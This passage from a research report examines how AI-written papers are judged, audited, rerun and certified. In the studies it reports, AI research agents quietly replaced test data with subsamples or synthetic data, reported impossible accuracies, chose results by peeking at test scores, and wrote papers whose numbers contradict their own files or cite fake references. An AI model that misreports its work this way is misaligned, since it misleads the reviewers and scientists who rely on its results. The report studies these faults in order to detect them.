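A single language model made the official integrity decisions, and the agent that ranked first used the same model. Lee and colleagues had this judge grade 52 papers four times each, and it gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them. They also asked the scientists to review papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. Among the major weaknesses they raised that were covered by the grading criteria, it agreed with about 80%.

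These tests do not establish whether the integrity verdicts are right. A judge can repeat the same mistake four times. Comparing its verdicts with the scientists' criticisms shows whether it misses faults that experts notice, but not how often it flags something that is fine. In addition, the scientists' questions were about research quality, not integrity.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers with the same instructions and criteria. Claude passed 12 at the integrity gate, whereas the official judge had passed six. The two judges agreed on 22 papers. Of the other eight, Claude passed seven that the official judge had failed, and failed one that the official judge had passed.

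The second judge thus passed seven of the 24 papers the first had failed and five of the six the first had passed. At those rates, it would pass about 51 of all 135 papers, compared with 21 for the first judge, but would still fail over 60%. This estimate is rough because the sample was small and left out papers with very large files. Nobody has checked by hand the criteria on which the judges disagreed, so it is unclear which judge is more accurate.

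The ranking of the agents is more reliable than the pass rate. Both judges found the fewest faults in papers by OpenAI's agents, followed by Anthropic's and then the open-weight models. The second judge, an Anthropic model, was most lenient towards Anthropic's agents, but the difference between vendors was not statistically significant. The two OpenAI agents also scored well ahead on the claim-to-evidence checker, which uses no language model. GPT-6 Astra's lead is therefore unlikely to come only from having graded itself. However, the agents ran in different harnesses, so some of the differences may come from the surrounding software.

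AI code audits can be useful, though an AI auditor can also be confidently wrong about simple facts. Agents4Science, a conference held in October 2025 for research done largely by AI systems, had Claude Code audit the submitted code. The conference's *Paper Submissions* page lists the audit results next to the reviewers' scores. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 295, about the discovery of new catalysts, shows that the submission's code generated its results with random numbers. The code was supposed to check candidate materials with density functional theory, a method for calculating their properties from quantum mechanics.

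The same auditor made a serious error in Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284, a study of whether AI reviewers accept fabricated papers. It rated the submission high risk, partly because the code called for GPT-5, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, which it said did not exist. All four had been available for at least two months, but the auditor relied on outdated knowledge. It labelled the finding critical and recommended asking the authors whether the names were typing errors.

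Other findings in the same report were sound. The submission contained no experimental results, only a link to an outside website, and no code for calculating the statistics in the paper. The auditor rated both the missing results and the supposedly non-existent models as critical, so a reader could not use the rating to tell the valid finding from the false one. A reader could check the missing results by opening the results folder and the models by looking at OpenAI's list.

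## Experiments on reviewers with and without logs and code

The auditors of the 135 AI-written papers could open every log and result file, but a referee usually has only the manuscript. Researchers measure how much a referee can catch from the manuscript alone by planting errors in papers and counting how many the reviewers report. Some have done the same with language models as reviewers, and one team compared the same model's verdicts with and without the logs and code.

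### Errors planted for human referees

Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) ran an experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, for *What errors do peer reviewers detect*. They inserted nine major and five minor errors of method into each of three papers, then sent all three to 607 reviewers. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an essay on peer review and predatory publishers.

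Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. Two of the three groups then received training, but it had little effect, and the averages for the later papers were only 2.71 and 3.0.

Journals often use several referees, and three who each found 29% of the errors independently would together find 64%. Real panels probably find fewer, because reviewers tend to notice the same errors. In all three papers, reviewers most often caught biased randomisation, a flaw in how patients are assigned to treatments. Over 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection noticed it, compared with under 40% of the others.

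These errors were in the manuscript itself. Reviewers missed most of them even though they didn't need any code or logs to find them.

### Arithmetic checks

Some errors can be found with a calculator. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) describe a program for this, statcheck, in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. It works in four steps:

1. It converts the article to plain text.
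2. It finds results in the standard format of psychology journals, such as "t(37) = −4.93, p < .001". This gives the test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and the p-value.
3. It recalculates the p-value from the other two numbers.
4. It compares the printed and recalculated values. A mismatch is an inconsistency, and it is a gross inconsistency if the two values fall on opposite sides of 0.05.

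Statcheck allows for rounding. If an article reports t(28) = 2.0 with p < .05, the recalculated p-value is 0.055, which looks like an error. But the unrounded statistic could be as high as 2.05, which gives a p-value of 0.0498, so statcheck accepts the result.

Nuijten and colleagues ran the program on 30,717 articles from 1985 to 2013 and extracted about 258,000 results. Half of the articles with usable results contained at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight contained a gross inconsistency. Gross inconsistencies were more common among results reported as significant, which could mean that authors check unwelcome results more carefully.

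The program skips most tables and any result in a non-standard format. It read about two thirds of the results found in a manual check of 49 articles. It also doesn't recognise corrections for multiple testing, so it can flag a correctly adjusted p-value as an error. That hardly mattered in psychology articles of the time, which rarely mentioned such corrections, but several of the AI agents that Gunsilius and colleagues tested apply them routinely.

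The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) needs only a mean and a sample size. Suppose 25 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 3.47. The answers are whole numbers, so their total must be too. A total of 86 gives a mean of 3.44 and a total of 87 gives 3.48, so 3.47 is impossible.

With 25 answers, only a quarter of two-decimal values are possible means, so the test would catch about three quarters of randomly mistyped means. With 100 or more answers, every two-decimal value is possible, so the test can't catch any of them.

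Both checks are good at catching copying mistakes but much less useful against the typical faults of AI agents. A mean wrongly taken from another run with the same number of participants passes GRIM because it is a real mean. All 26 minimum-wage regressions would pass a recalculation of their p-values, whichever one the agent chose to report.

### Language models as error-finders

Language models can also check derivations, figures and claims in the text, which fixed rules do not cover. For *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) built a checker with GPT-5 and ran it on 2,500 papers randomly sampled from two leading machine-learning conferences and a journal. One model looked for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or numbers that differ between text and table. A second model then tried to remove false alarms.

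The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers and an average of 4.7 per paper. Just over half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics, and most were minor. To measure how often the flags were right, the researchers checked all 316 flags in 60 papers by hand and confirmed 263, or 83%. They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates hold for the whole sample, the average paper has about 6.5 objective mistakes (4.7 × 0.83 / 0.60). This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

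Newer systems find somewhat more errors. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. The best system, which used GPT-5.5 to review a paper passage by passage while keeping a running summary, caught 71.6% of them. The same model caught 59.8% when it reviewed the whole paper in one pass. Pooling the findings of six models raised the figure to 83.3%, because the models missed different errors. After the system opened to the public, users liked its comments 1.44 times as often as they disliked them. Most complaints were about false alarms and trivial points.

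*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) reports a similar result in psychology. GPT-5.5 found 71 of 100 planted errors for about 30 cents per paper. Refine, the commercial referee that two economics publishers have adopted, found 57 for about $50 per paper, though it caught some that the other systems missed. All the systems together found 93.

In all seven errors that no system found, Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. From one paper, Litvak removed the preregistration details and the statement that the authors had reported all measures and exclusions. No system flagged the possibility of unreported measures. Failing to notice omissions is a serious weakness for detecting a hidden search, because the only sign of one in a paper is also missing information.

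GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper. Only a small share of these could have matched the 71 errors it found, and Litvak did not check whether the rest were correct. An editor would have to read all 512 to find the useful ones.

A model that reads only the paper is also poorly placed to judge whether the code works. For a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis of Results in the ML Research Field*, Opritoiu (2026) asked Gemini 3 Flash to predict the outcomes of 40 reproduction attempts by independent researchers, and it was right in 14 cases. In a separate test with ten false claims of available code, the model took its evidence from the authors' checklist instead of the main text in eight cases.

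In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) distinguishes checking that a paper is what it claims to be from judging its scientific value. AI tools are well suited to the first task, which includes looking for fake citations or missing files. Hullman argues that passing such checks is necessary but not sufficient for good science, and that authors will adapt to whatever signals reviewers reward, as in Fourie's model, where authors can run the screens themselves first.

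### An invented task for two AI scientist systems

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested what a reviewer gains from logs and code, which experiments with planted errors in manuscripts can't measure. They first studied how two AI systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, go wrong when they carry out research from start to finish. The AI Scientist v2 is the successor to the system that Beel and colleagues tested.

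The researchers invented a new problem because a system might repeat what it had read in training on a familiar one. Each item is a row of symbols, each with one of four shapes and one of four colours. A hidden rule labels each row as accepted or rejected. The rule combines several conditions, such as "exactly three triangles", "the fourth symbol is red" or "an even number of squares". The AI system has to develop a method that learns to predict the label from examples.

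Luo and colleagues used this task to look for four pitfalls: choosing easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, reporting only flattering metrics, and selecting results after seeing the test scores.

#### Choosing easy benchmarks

The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets, which had meaningless names and ranged from easy to extremely hard. The prompt listed the best previous score on each, which was higher for the easier datasets. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels. When the researchers removed the scores, that share fell to 18%, close to the 20% expected by chance. Agent Laboratory picked the first four datasets on the list, regardless of difficulty, in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. A reader of the resulting paper could not tell how the system had picked its datasets.

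#### Leaking test data

To detect leakage, the researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random. No method can predict random flips, so a valid score should be at most about 80% or 70%, respectively. A much higher score would mean that the system had seen the test labels or had not used the real test set.

Neither system trained on the test data, but both sometimes replaced it with a subsample or synthetic data. In one of 20 runs, Agent Laboratory evaluated its method on only part of the dataset, and in another it made up a synthetic dataset to save time. Neither paper disclosed this. The AI Scientist v2 used subsamples or synthetic data in five of its 20 runs, and its papers did not always mention this. Three of those runs reported 100% accuracy where the accuracy limit was 70% or 80%, and a fourth reported 97%.

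A referee with only the paper would not have known about the flipped labels. They would have seen a perfect score on a task where the best earlier method reached 70%, which is suspicious but could also be a breakthrough. By reading the code, they would have found out which it was.

#### Reporting flattering metrics

For the third pitfall, Luo and colleagues defined two equally reasonable measures of accuracy. One gives more weight to rows with many different shapes and the other to rows with many different colours. The shape-weighted version is

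Σ Cᵢ × (1 if item i is correct, otherwise 0) / Σ Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the number of different shapes in row i. By flipping labels only among the rows with the most shapes or the most colours, the researchers could make either measure look worse on the test data.

They found no clear sign that the systems picked the more flattering measure. When the prompt listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs, even when it was less favourable. When the colour measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used others, such as training loss. The choices were arbitrary, but a reader who saw only one measure could not have ruled out deliberate selection.

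#### Selecting on test results

The fourth pitfall produced the most striking result. Both systems run several experiments and use an internal scoring step to decide which one to develop or report. They should choose by performance on the training data and on validation data, a separate portion used to compare methods during development, and use the test data only for the final evaluation.

Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst. Normally, the experiment with the best training and validation scores also had the best test score, so it was impossible to tell from the system's choice which scores it was using. They then inverted the test scores, giving the best one to the experiment with the worst training and validation scores, and left everything else unchanged. They had the system make each choice ten times.

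| Rank on training and validation data | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, inverted test scores | The AI Scientist v2, original scores | The AI Scientist v2, inverted test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

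With the original scores, The AI Scientist v2 never chose the worst-trained candidate, but it did so 49% of the time when that candidate had the best test score. Agent Laboratory's choices were affected less.

The inverted scores are artificial. A method that performs worst in training and best on the test would make a careful researcher suspect a bug. The 49% therefore measures how much weight the system gives to test scores, not how often it picks a bad method in normal use. When several candidates are about equally good, choosing by test score inflates the reported result, as Viakhirev and colleagues calculated. Developers could prevent this by withholding test scores until the system has chosen a method.

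### Detection with and without the record

Luo and colleagues then tested whether a reviewer could find these pitfalls. For each pitfall, they assembled 200 projects, half of which contained it. The reviewer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt that explained the task and what to look for. It judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, trace logs and code.

In the table, hits are the flawed projects that the model flagged, and false alarms are the sound projects that it flagged.

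| Pitfall | Hits, paper alone | False alarms, paper alone | Hits, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy benchmarks | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Metric misuse | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selecting on test results | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code. The improvement was largest for data leakage, which is often visible in the code that splits the data. Even with the logs and code, the model raised many false alarms about benchmark choice, perhaps because a benchmark's suitability is partly a matter of judgement.

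The comparison probably exaggerates how much logs and code help reviewers find some faults. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them. For leakage, they edited the code to mix test data into the training set and changed the logs to match. If the paper's text stayed the same, reviewers who saw only the paper could not have found the fault.

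The model was also told which pitfall to look for, whereas an ordinary referee has to consider every possible fault. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, fast model from 2025, and a current one would probably make better use of the logs. A current model might also do better with the paper alone on pitfalls that can leave clues in the text, such as benchmark choice.

The logs were complete and, apart from the planted changes, accurate. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not work against deliberate concealment or faults that never appear in the logs. They also tested logs and code only together, so the table can't show which helped more.

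### What a flag is worth

The 74% accuracy was measured on a set in which half the projects are flawed. A reviewer needs to know how likely a paper is to be flawed once the model has flagged it, and that depends on how common the flaw is.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 papers have a particular flaw. Given only the papers, the model flags 47% of the flawed ones (94) and 44% of the 800 sound ones (352). Only 94 of the 446 flags, or 21%, are correct. That is barely above the 20% of all papers that have the flaw, so a flag adds almost no information.

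With logs and code, the model flags 156 flawed papers and 240 sound ones, so 39% of its flags are correct. This is nearly twice the original 20%, but if an editor rejected every flagged paper, about six in ten of the rejected papers would not have the flaw.

The absence of a flag is more informative when the model has the logs and code. It then leaves 604 papers unflagged, of which 44 are flawed, so the risk that a paper is flawed falls from 20% to 7% if it is not flagged. When the model has only the papers, the risk falls only to 19%.

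| Share of papers with the flaw | Chance of a flaw if flagged, paper alone | Chance of a flaw if flagged, with logs and code | Chance of a flaw if not flagged, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 12% | 2% |
| 20% | 21% | 39% | 7% |
| 50% | 52% | 72% | 24% |
| 84% | 85% | 93% | 62% |

The last row uses the share of the 135 AI-written papers that failed the integrity gate. The row is only illustrative because those papers had different faults, but it shows that a clean result is little reassurance when most papers are flawed.

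Each of these figures covers one pitfall, but a reviewer would want to check for all four, and every check can raise a false alarm. If the checks' errors were independent, 77% of papers with none of the flaws would receive at least one false alarm at the rates with logs and code (1 − 0.58 × 0.78 × 0.71 × 0.73).

False alarms are therefore the more urgent problem. If 20% of papers were flawed and the model still caught 78% of them, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 30% to about 5% for four in five flags to be correct. Until then, a flag is useful mainly as a reason to check the part of the log the model points to.

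### Scores from the manuscript and from the workspace

ResearchArena provides evidence from papers without planted faults. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three agents each write 39 computer science papers, for a total of 117. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.6, Codex on GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code on Moonshot AI's K2.5. The agents chose their own research questions within 13 topics and ran all the experiments.

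Each paper went through three kinds of review. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI system that scores papers from 0 to 10, read only the manuscript. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files by hand.

The project page for *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?* breaks down the manual inspection results by type. A results mismatch means numbers in the paper differ from those in the output files. A setting mismatch means the paper describes components or settings that differ from those in the code.

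| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score from the manuscript alone | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Average score with code, logs and results | 4.59 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers with both kinds of mismatch | 12 (31%) | 2 (5%) | 30 (77%) |
| Papers with at least one kind | 28 (72%) | 5 (13%) | 39 (100%) |
| Papers with fake references | 14 (36%) | 3 (8%) | 28 (72%) |

Zhang and colleagues' headline mismatch figures (31%, 5% and 77%) include only papers with both kinds of mismatch. The much higher figures in the fourth row also include papers with just one kind.

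Judged by the manuscripts alone, Claude Code's papers scored an average of 5.45, about the same as the 5.42 that the Stanford reviewer would give an average human submission to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. But 28 of its 39 papers did not match their own files, and the researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers in the study was good enough for a top venue.

The Stanford scores were also a weak guide to the quality of human papers. Accepted ICLR papers averaged 5.59 and rejected ones 5.34, a gap of 0.25 points, while human referees had scored the same two groups 1.52 points apart. The written reviews separated the two groups better than the scores did. Zhang and colleagues read the reviews for a recommendation and found that they supported acceptance for 76% of the accepted human papers, 52% of the rejected ones and 41% of Claude Code's papers.

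The drop in scores between the first two rows could be due to the change in reviewers rather than to what they found in the files. Reviewers differed greatly in severity. Codex gave the same 117 papers an average of 2.9 and Kimi Code gave them 5.7, a difference several times larger than the drop. The human papers had no review with code and logs, so their scores might have fallen too.

A comparison within each agent's papers avoids some of this problem. Some topics required graphics processors (GPUs), and others required only ordinary processors. When reviewers saw only the manuscript, Kimi Code's GPU papers scored 4.32 and its other papers 4.12. When reviewers also had the files, the GPU papers scored 3.19 and the others 3.69. A generally stricter panel would have lowered both groups' scores without reversing their order. Zhang and colleagues explain that agents can write polished papers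 in well-known GPU fields such as computer vision, but that the experiments are harder to run correctly and incomplete runs show up only in the files.

A referee can find some of the faults without the files. Looking up every reference in the manuscripts would alone have exposed 45 of the 117 papers. Having the files also does not guarantee that a reviewer will use them well. Codex reported the most cases of fabricated results, followed by Claude Code, and the researchers confirmed most of what both tools found. Kimi Code had the same files but checked them only superficially, reported the fewest problems and raised some false alarms.

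## Reruns by a trusted third party

For many papers, no referee will ever receive the data. Lars Vilhuber, the data editor of the American Economic Association (AEA), leads a team that checks the data and code behind articles in the association's journals. The team assessed 384 papers in 2025, and 62% of them used restricted data, according to *TRACE* (Vilhuber, 2026). It obtained private access to the data for 45% of those restricted papers. That left about 130 papers, a third of the total, whose numbers even a specialist team could not check against the data.

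A third party with access can rerun the analysis and vouch for it. How much this helps a referee depends on what the third party compared and where they got the files.

### Certificates for confidential data

In *Certify reproducibility with confidential data* (Pérignon, Gadouche and colleagues, 2019), a group of French researchers and data managers described a specialised agency, accredited by the producers of confidential data, that certifies whether a researcher's code and data give the published results. Christophe Pérignon and Christophe Hurlin founded such an agency, cascad, the same year. It is a non-profit laboratory with funding from the French national research centre and several universities. Its partner CASD is the secure centre where researchers use confidential French records, including those of the national statistics institute. CASD's *Reproducibility Certification* sets out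 the procedure:

1. The author sends cascad the paper, the commented code and a file that lists the datasets, the software and the versions.
2. CASD puts the code and the confidential data on a virtual machine (a simulated computer on its servers), which is separate from the one the author used.
3. A cascad reviewer with official clearance reruns the code there and compares the output with the paper's tables and figures.
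4. Cascad sends the author a certificate, usually 15 to 30 days after the start.

The author pays cascad €500. CASD covers its own costs for a project's first certification and charges €2,000 for each later one. CASD reports more than 30 certifications since the pilot.

*Increasing Trust in Research with Third-Party Reproducibility Certification* explains that the reviewer gets a copy of the same raw data from CASD rather than from the author. An author therefore cannot pass the check by editing the data file, as they could if a journal reran the files they had deposited.

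Cascad also checks papers for journals. Pérignon's *The Role of Third-Party Verification in Research Reproducibility* (2024) reports about 80 such checks for the AEA and the Royal Economic Society. In these cases, cascad sends a report to the journal's data editor. The editor decides whether the paper passes, because cascad may not know the standards of the field. Cascad promises its best efforts but accepts no liability if the results turn out not to be reproducible.

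A certificate is informative because many analyses fail. When Cascad reran the code of 168 teams from the finance study by Menkveld and colleagues, it got exactly the same results only 52% of the time. Pérignon also cites an estimate that checking would cost an average of $763 per paper if 12 leading economics journals each ran their own team, but $330 if they shared one. The case for sharing is stronger still for confidential data. Researchers had published 134 articles based on CASD data in 91 journals, and each journal would have needed its own accreditation to check its articles.

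Readers can also learn more from a refusal to share data when a trusted third party is available to check it. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study of chloroquine and deaths from COVID-19, based on data held by the company Surgisphere. The authors arranged an independent review, but Surgisphere would not transfer the full dataset to the reviewers, and the authors asked for a retraction about two weeks after publication. A company can plausibly say that it can't give patient records to the public, but withholding them from a reviewer bound to confidentiality is much harder to justify. Readers can therefore treat that refusal with more suspicion, as in the disclosure models of Milgrom and Dye.

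### Journal staff and volunteers

The AEA's checks are by far the largest operation of this kind. Vilhuber's laboratory at Cornell University has handled about 2,791 manuscripts since 2019 and written 4,470 reports, according to the AEA Data Editor. Each report lists what the authors need to fix, and most papers need no more than two rounds. Undergraduates do almost all the checks after about 20 hours of training. They can check whether a script reproduces the published coefficient, but they can't be expected to notice that an economist chose the wrong control group.

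The AEA pays for the staff, and Cornell contributes the computing time. The AEA Data Editor expects the association to cut the budget in the coming years.

Referees gain little from these reports, because cascad checks articles for the AEA after the journal has conditionally accepted them, when the referees have finished. Pérignon recommends that authors also have their work checked before submission. The journal would still have to repeat the check, because authors usually change the analysis during review.

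CODECHECK has a less demanding standard. A volunteer runs the author's code on the author's data and contacts the author if something breaks. When the code works, the volunteer writes a certificate, which anyone can cite. *CODECHECK* (Eglen and Nüst, 2026) summarizes the test as "was the code reproducible once for someone else?" The volunteer confirms that the code generates the expected number of output files, but does not have to check their contents or whether the code is valid. Readers can compare the files with the paper themselves.

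Eglen and Nüst report that they have yet to fail in a reproduction, whereas 74% of the R files in the Dataverse study stopped with an error at the first attempt. The difference is probably because authors help repair the code until it runs, and because of the kind of author who volunteers. Eglen and Nüst also admit that the system is "very easy to cheat". A script that just printed stored numbers would produce the right number of files.

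CODECHECK requires freely available data, so it can't check analyses of confidential records. Volunteers do most of the work, and ZBW's *Codecheck* describes one scheme in which someone checks their code in return. The AGILE conference on geographic information assigns one reproducibility reviewer to each accepted full paper. According to AGILE's *Reproducibility Review and Guidelines*, the conference publishes a report even when the reproduction succeeds only in part, so a reader has to open the report to learn which results the reviewer reproduced.

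### Signing the original run

Vilhuber and colleagues propose to avoid the second run altogether. Under their TRACE framework, the organisation whose computers ran the analysis in the first place documents that run and signs the record. A restricted data centre already controls most of the process, since the researcher works on its machines and receives only the code and the outputs that its staff have cleared. TRACE adds a few steps:

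1. The centre lists all the files before the run, with a checksum for each. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and any change to the file changes it.
2. It records how it processed the files, including the software, the timing and whether the run was isolated from outside influence.
3. It lists the files again after the run, and once more after staff have removed confidential material.
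4. It puts these descriptions into a standard vocabulary and adds a cryptographic signature, which nobody else can forge without the centre's secret key.

A referee without the data can then calculate the checksums of the published code and output files and compare them with the signed list. If someone altered a coefficient in an output file after the run, that file's checksum would not match the list. The referee must still compare the output file with the paper, because an author or an agent can copy the wrong number from a genuine file.

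According to Vilhuber, the signature on such a record shows only that the organisation followed its stated process, not that the package is complete or the analysis is correct. An analysis with a faulty merge would still receive a valid signature.

TRACE is most useful for runs that nobody can repeat. If an analysis used a commercial language model that the provider has since withdrawn, a signed record would at least preserve evidence of what existed at the time. TRACE requires little extra computation, which the host organisation provides. A first working system, SIVACOR, lets authors run their package on a trusted organisation's computers before submission. Vilhuber estimates that 20 to 40% of AEA submissions would be suitable for it. The World Bank and some central banks are adding TRACE to their own systems.

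| Arrangement | Volume | Who pays | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascad with CASD | More than 30 certifications | Mainly the author | The code gives the paper's tables and figures when run on the original confidential data |
| AEA data editor | About 400 articles a year | The AEA and Cornell | The team has checked the package, and has rerun it where it could get the data |
| CODECHECK | 51 checks by August 2022, according to CODECHECK (2022) | Volunteers, through their time | The code ran once for someone else and produced the expected files |
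| TRACE | In early use | The organisation that hosts the run | The listed code created the listed outputs under the recorded conditions |

### How drug regulators check companies' analyses

Drug regulators have far more power than a journal, because a company cannot sell its product without their approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives individual patients' records. Its statisticians validate the company's analyses and examine how robust the findings are, according to FDA's *Office of Biostatistics*. *Reviews Complete and Acceptable?*, an older FDA handbook, gives examples in which a reviewer analyses a group of patients that the company did not, or disagrees with the company about which patients to count.

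The European Medicines Agency (EMA) has mostly worked from what companies wrote about their data. In 2012, *Deficiencies in the transfer and availability of clinical trials evidence* contrasted this with the FDA's approach. EMA's *Use of clinical study data in medicine evaluation* still describes companies sending summaries, or patient data in PDF listings that are hard to analyse.

The influenza drug Relenza shows how this can affect a decision. Mulinari and Davis (2017), in *Why European and United States drug regulators are not speaking with one voice*, compared the FDA's review with that of the Swedish regulator, which led the assessment for Europe. The manufacturer, Glaxo Wellcome, had run three main trials. Among patients with confirmed influenza, the drug shortened symptoms by 2.5 days in the European trial and 1.5 days in the southern hemisphere trial. In the North American trial,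 the largest, the difference was one day (p = 0.078).

The company argued that this result came close to significance and should count as less positive rather than negative. The FDA's statistician, Michael Elashoff, had the data and tried other tests and outcome measures, most of which did not show the trend. The FDA also rejected the company's request to pool the trials. The FDA-approved label says that trials found no consistent difference in complications such as pneumonia. Since 2001, the European label has cited a pooled analysis that found significantly fewer complications.

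Mulinari and Davis attribute the different labels largely to the Swedish regulator's reliance on summaries compiled by the company. They studied one drug, and the Swedish assessor declined an interview. The FDA also had reason to give the North American trial extra weight, since it was deciding for American patients. Still, a referee who saw only "p = 0.078" could not have known how fragile the trend was. Elashoff's work tested robustness, and none of the certificates above includes such a test.

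The EMA began a pilot in 2022 in which companies voluntarily submit patient-level data. Its interim report, *Proof-of-concept pilot on using data from clinical studies in medicines evaluation*, covers the first five applications. In a survey of participants, 83% said the data added value to the assessment in at least one respect, and 93% saw a benefit for choosing which trial sites to inspect. Regulators could answer some questions from the data instead of sending them to the company, and they found statistical analysis most useful for complex applications where the balance of benefit and risk was in dispute. The pilot also showed that European regulators are short of expertise in statistical programming and biostatistics.

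These are participants' opinions, based on five applications from companies that had agreed to share data. The interim findings don't show how often a reanalysis contradicted a company or changed a decision, which is what a journal considering a similar scheme would most want to know. EMA's *Network Data Steering Group (NDSG)* (2026) reports that regulators had selected thirteen applications by December 2025. A follow-up report is planned for the end of 2026, according to Psarelli's *Submission of clinical study data at EMA* (2025). The European Commission has proposed making such data a routine part of new applications, but Psarelli does not expect the new law to take effect before 2028.

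### Proof from hardware or mathematics

All these arrangements require trust in an organisation. Two technologies could replace some of that trust, though neither is routinely used in scientific review.

Trusted hardware is a processor that encrypts the memory of a sealed area so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The processor calculates a checksum of the program in that area and signs it with a key the manufacturer built into the chip. A hospital could load its patient records and an author's script into such a machine. The referee would receive the regression table with a signed statement of which script produced it, and could verify the signature without seeing the records.

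Cloud companies rent these machines at or somewhat above their ordinary prices, and the encryption typically slows a computation by between a few per cent and a few tens of per cent. The referee has to trust the manufacturer and whoever has physical access to the machine. In 2025 security researchers extracted signing keys from such processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000, and someone with a stolen key can sign a computation that never took place, so the author should not have physical access to the machine.

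A zero-knowledge proof needs no special chip. The author publishes a commitment, a short code that fixes the dataset without revealing it. Software then translates the analysis into a long list of simple equations, each linking one intermediate value to the next. The author's computer produces a proof that the author has a dataset that matches the commitment and satisfies every equation. The method encodes the values so that a single false step would disturb the proof almost everywhere. The referee's computer can therefore detect a false step with near certainty by checking a few random places, usually in seconds or less. The check reveals nothing else about the data.

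Most of the computation goes into producing the proof, which for general-purpose programs has typically taken ten thousand to a million times as much computation as the analysis itself. At 100,000 times, a regression that runs in a tenth of a second would need nearly three hours, which is feasible for an author. A one-hour simulation would need more than 11 years on the same machine. Methods designed for one type of calculation can require far less computation. Authors would also have to rewrite their analyses, because proof systems work with whole numbers rather than the decimals that statistical software uses.

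Neither technology shows that the data are real. An author who invents data for 410 restaurants can commit to the file and prove, correctly, that the regression returns 2.97. To guard against this, the body that collected the data would have to sign them first, which again requires a trusted organisation.

### Runs that never reach the certifier

Suppose a researcher had an agent run 26 specifications for the minimum-wage paper and sent only the best one to a certifier. Cascad would find that the script returns the printed estimate. A TRACE record would show that the script created the output file, and a zero-knowledge proof would prove the same thing mathematically. All three results would be correct, but they would look the same if the researcher had run only one regression.

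The FDA can partly avoid this problem because it learns about studies from more than the final report. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the FDA held the results of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, 23 of which remained unpublished. *Effectiveness of antidepressants* reports that the FDA judged 38 of the 74 to be positive, and that all but one of those were published in a journal. So by the FDA's standard, 51% of all the trials were positive, compared with 73% of the published ones. Rerunning the published analyses would not have revealed the missing trials, which the FDA knew about because the companies had registered them.

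Registration covers trials but not every regression that a company tries on its own computers, so the FDA relies on the plan for those. *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents* (Turner, 2005) explains that FDA reviewers typically return to the protocol the company submitted before the study, to check that it did not form its hypothesis after seeing the results. If the company reports the analysis it had fixed in advance, its other attempts do not matter.

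For research without a binding plan, every run would have to pass through the certified system. That is realistic where the data cannot leave a secure centre, because every analysis then happens on the centre's machines. The centre could sign a record of each run, much like the tamper-evident logs proposed for AI agents, and state how many runs there were. It would also have to keep the code and output of each run, because a script can loop through hundreds of regressions in what counts as a single run.

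An author could still try out analyses elsewhere, for example on a public extract of the same records, and then submit only one run. This would do no harm if the practice data were independent of the confidential data, but if the extract contained the same people, the search through analyses would be hidden again.

If an AI agent does the analysis inside the centre, the staff could also estimate the selection by replaying the agent, as Gunsilius and colleagues did. The staff would need a model that runs on the centre's own computers, because they could not send the confidential records to an outside provider.

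## Supervising and auditing AI research agents

A certifier who sees only the finished run cannot tell how many other runs came before it. Authors, data centres and journals can reduce that uncertainty by setting rules before an AI agent starts and keeping records while it works. Most of these safeguards are new, and few have been tested more than once.

### Plans written before the analysis

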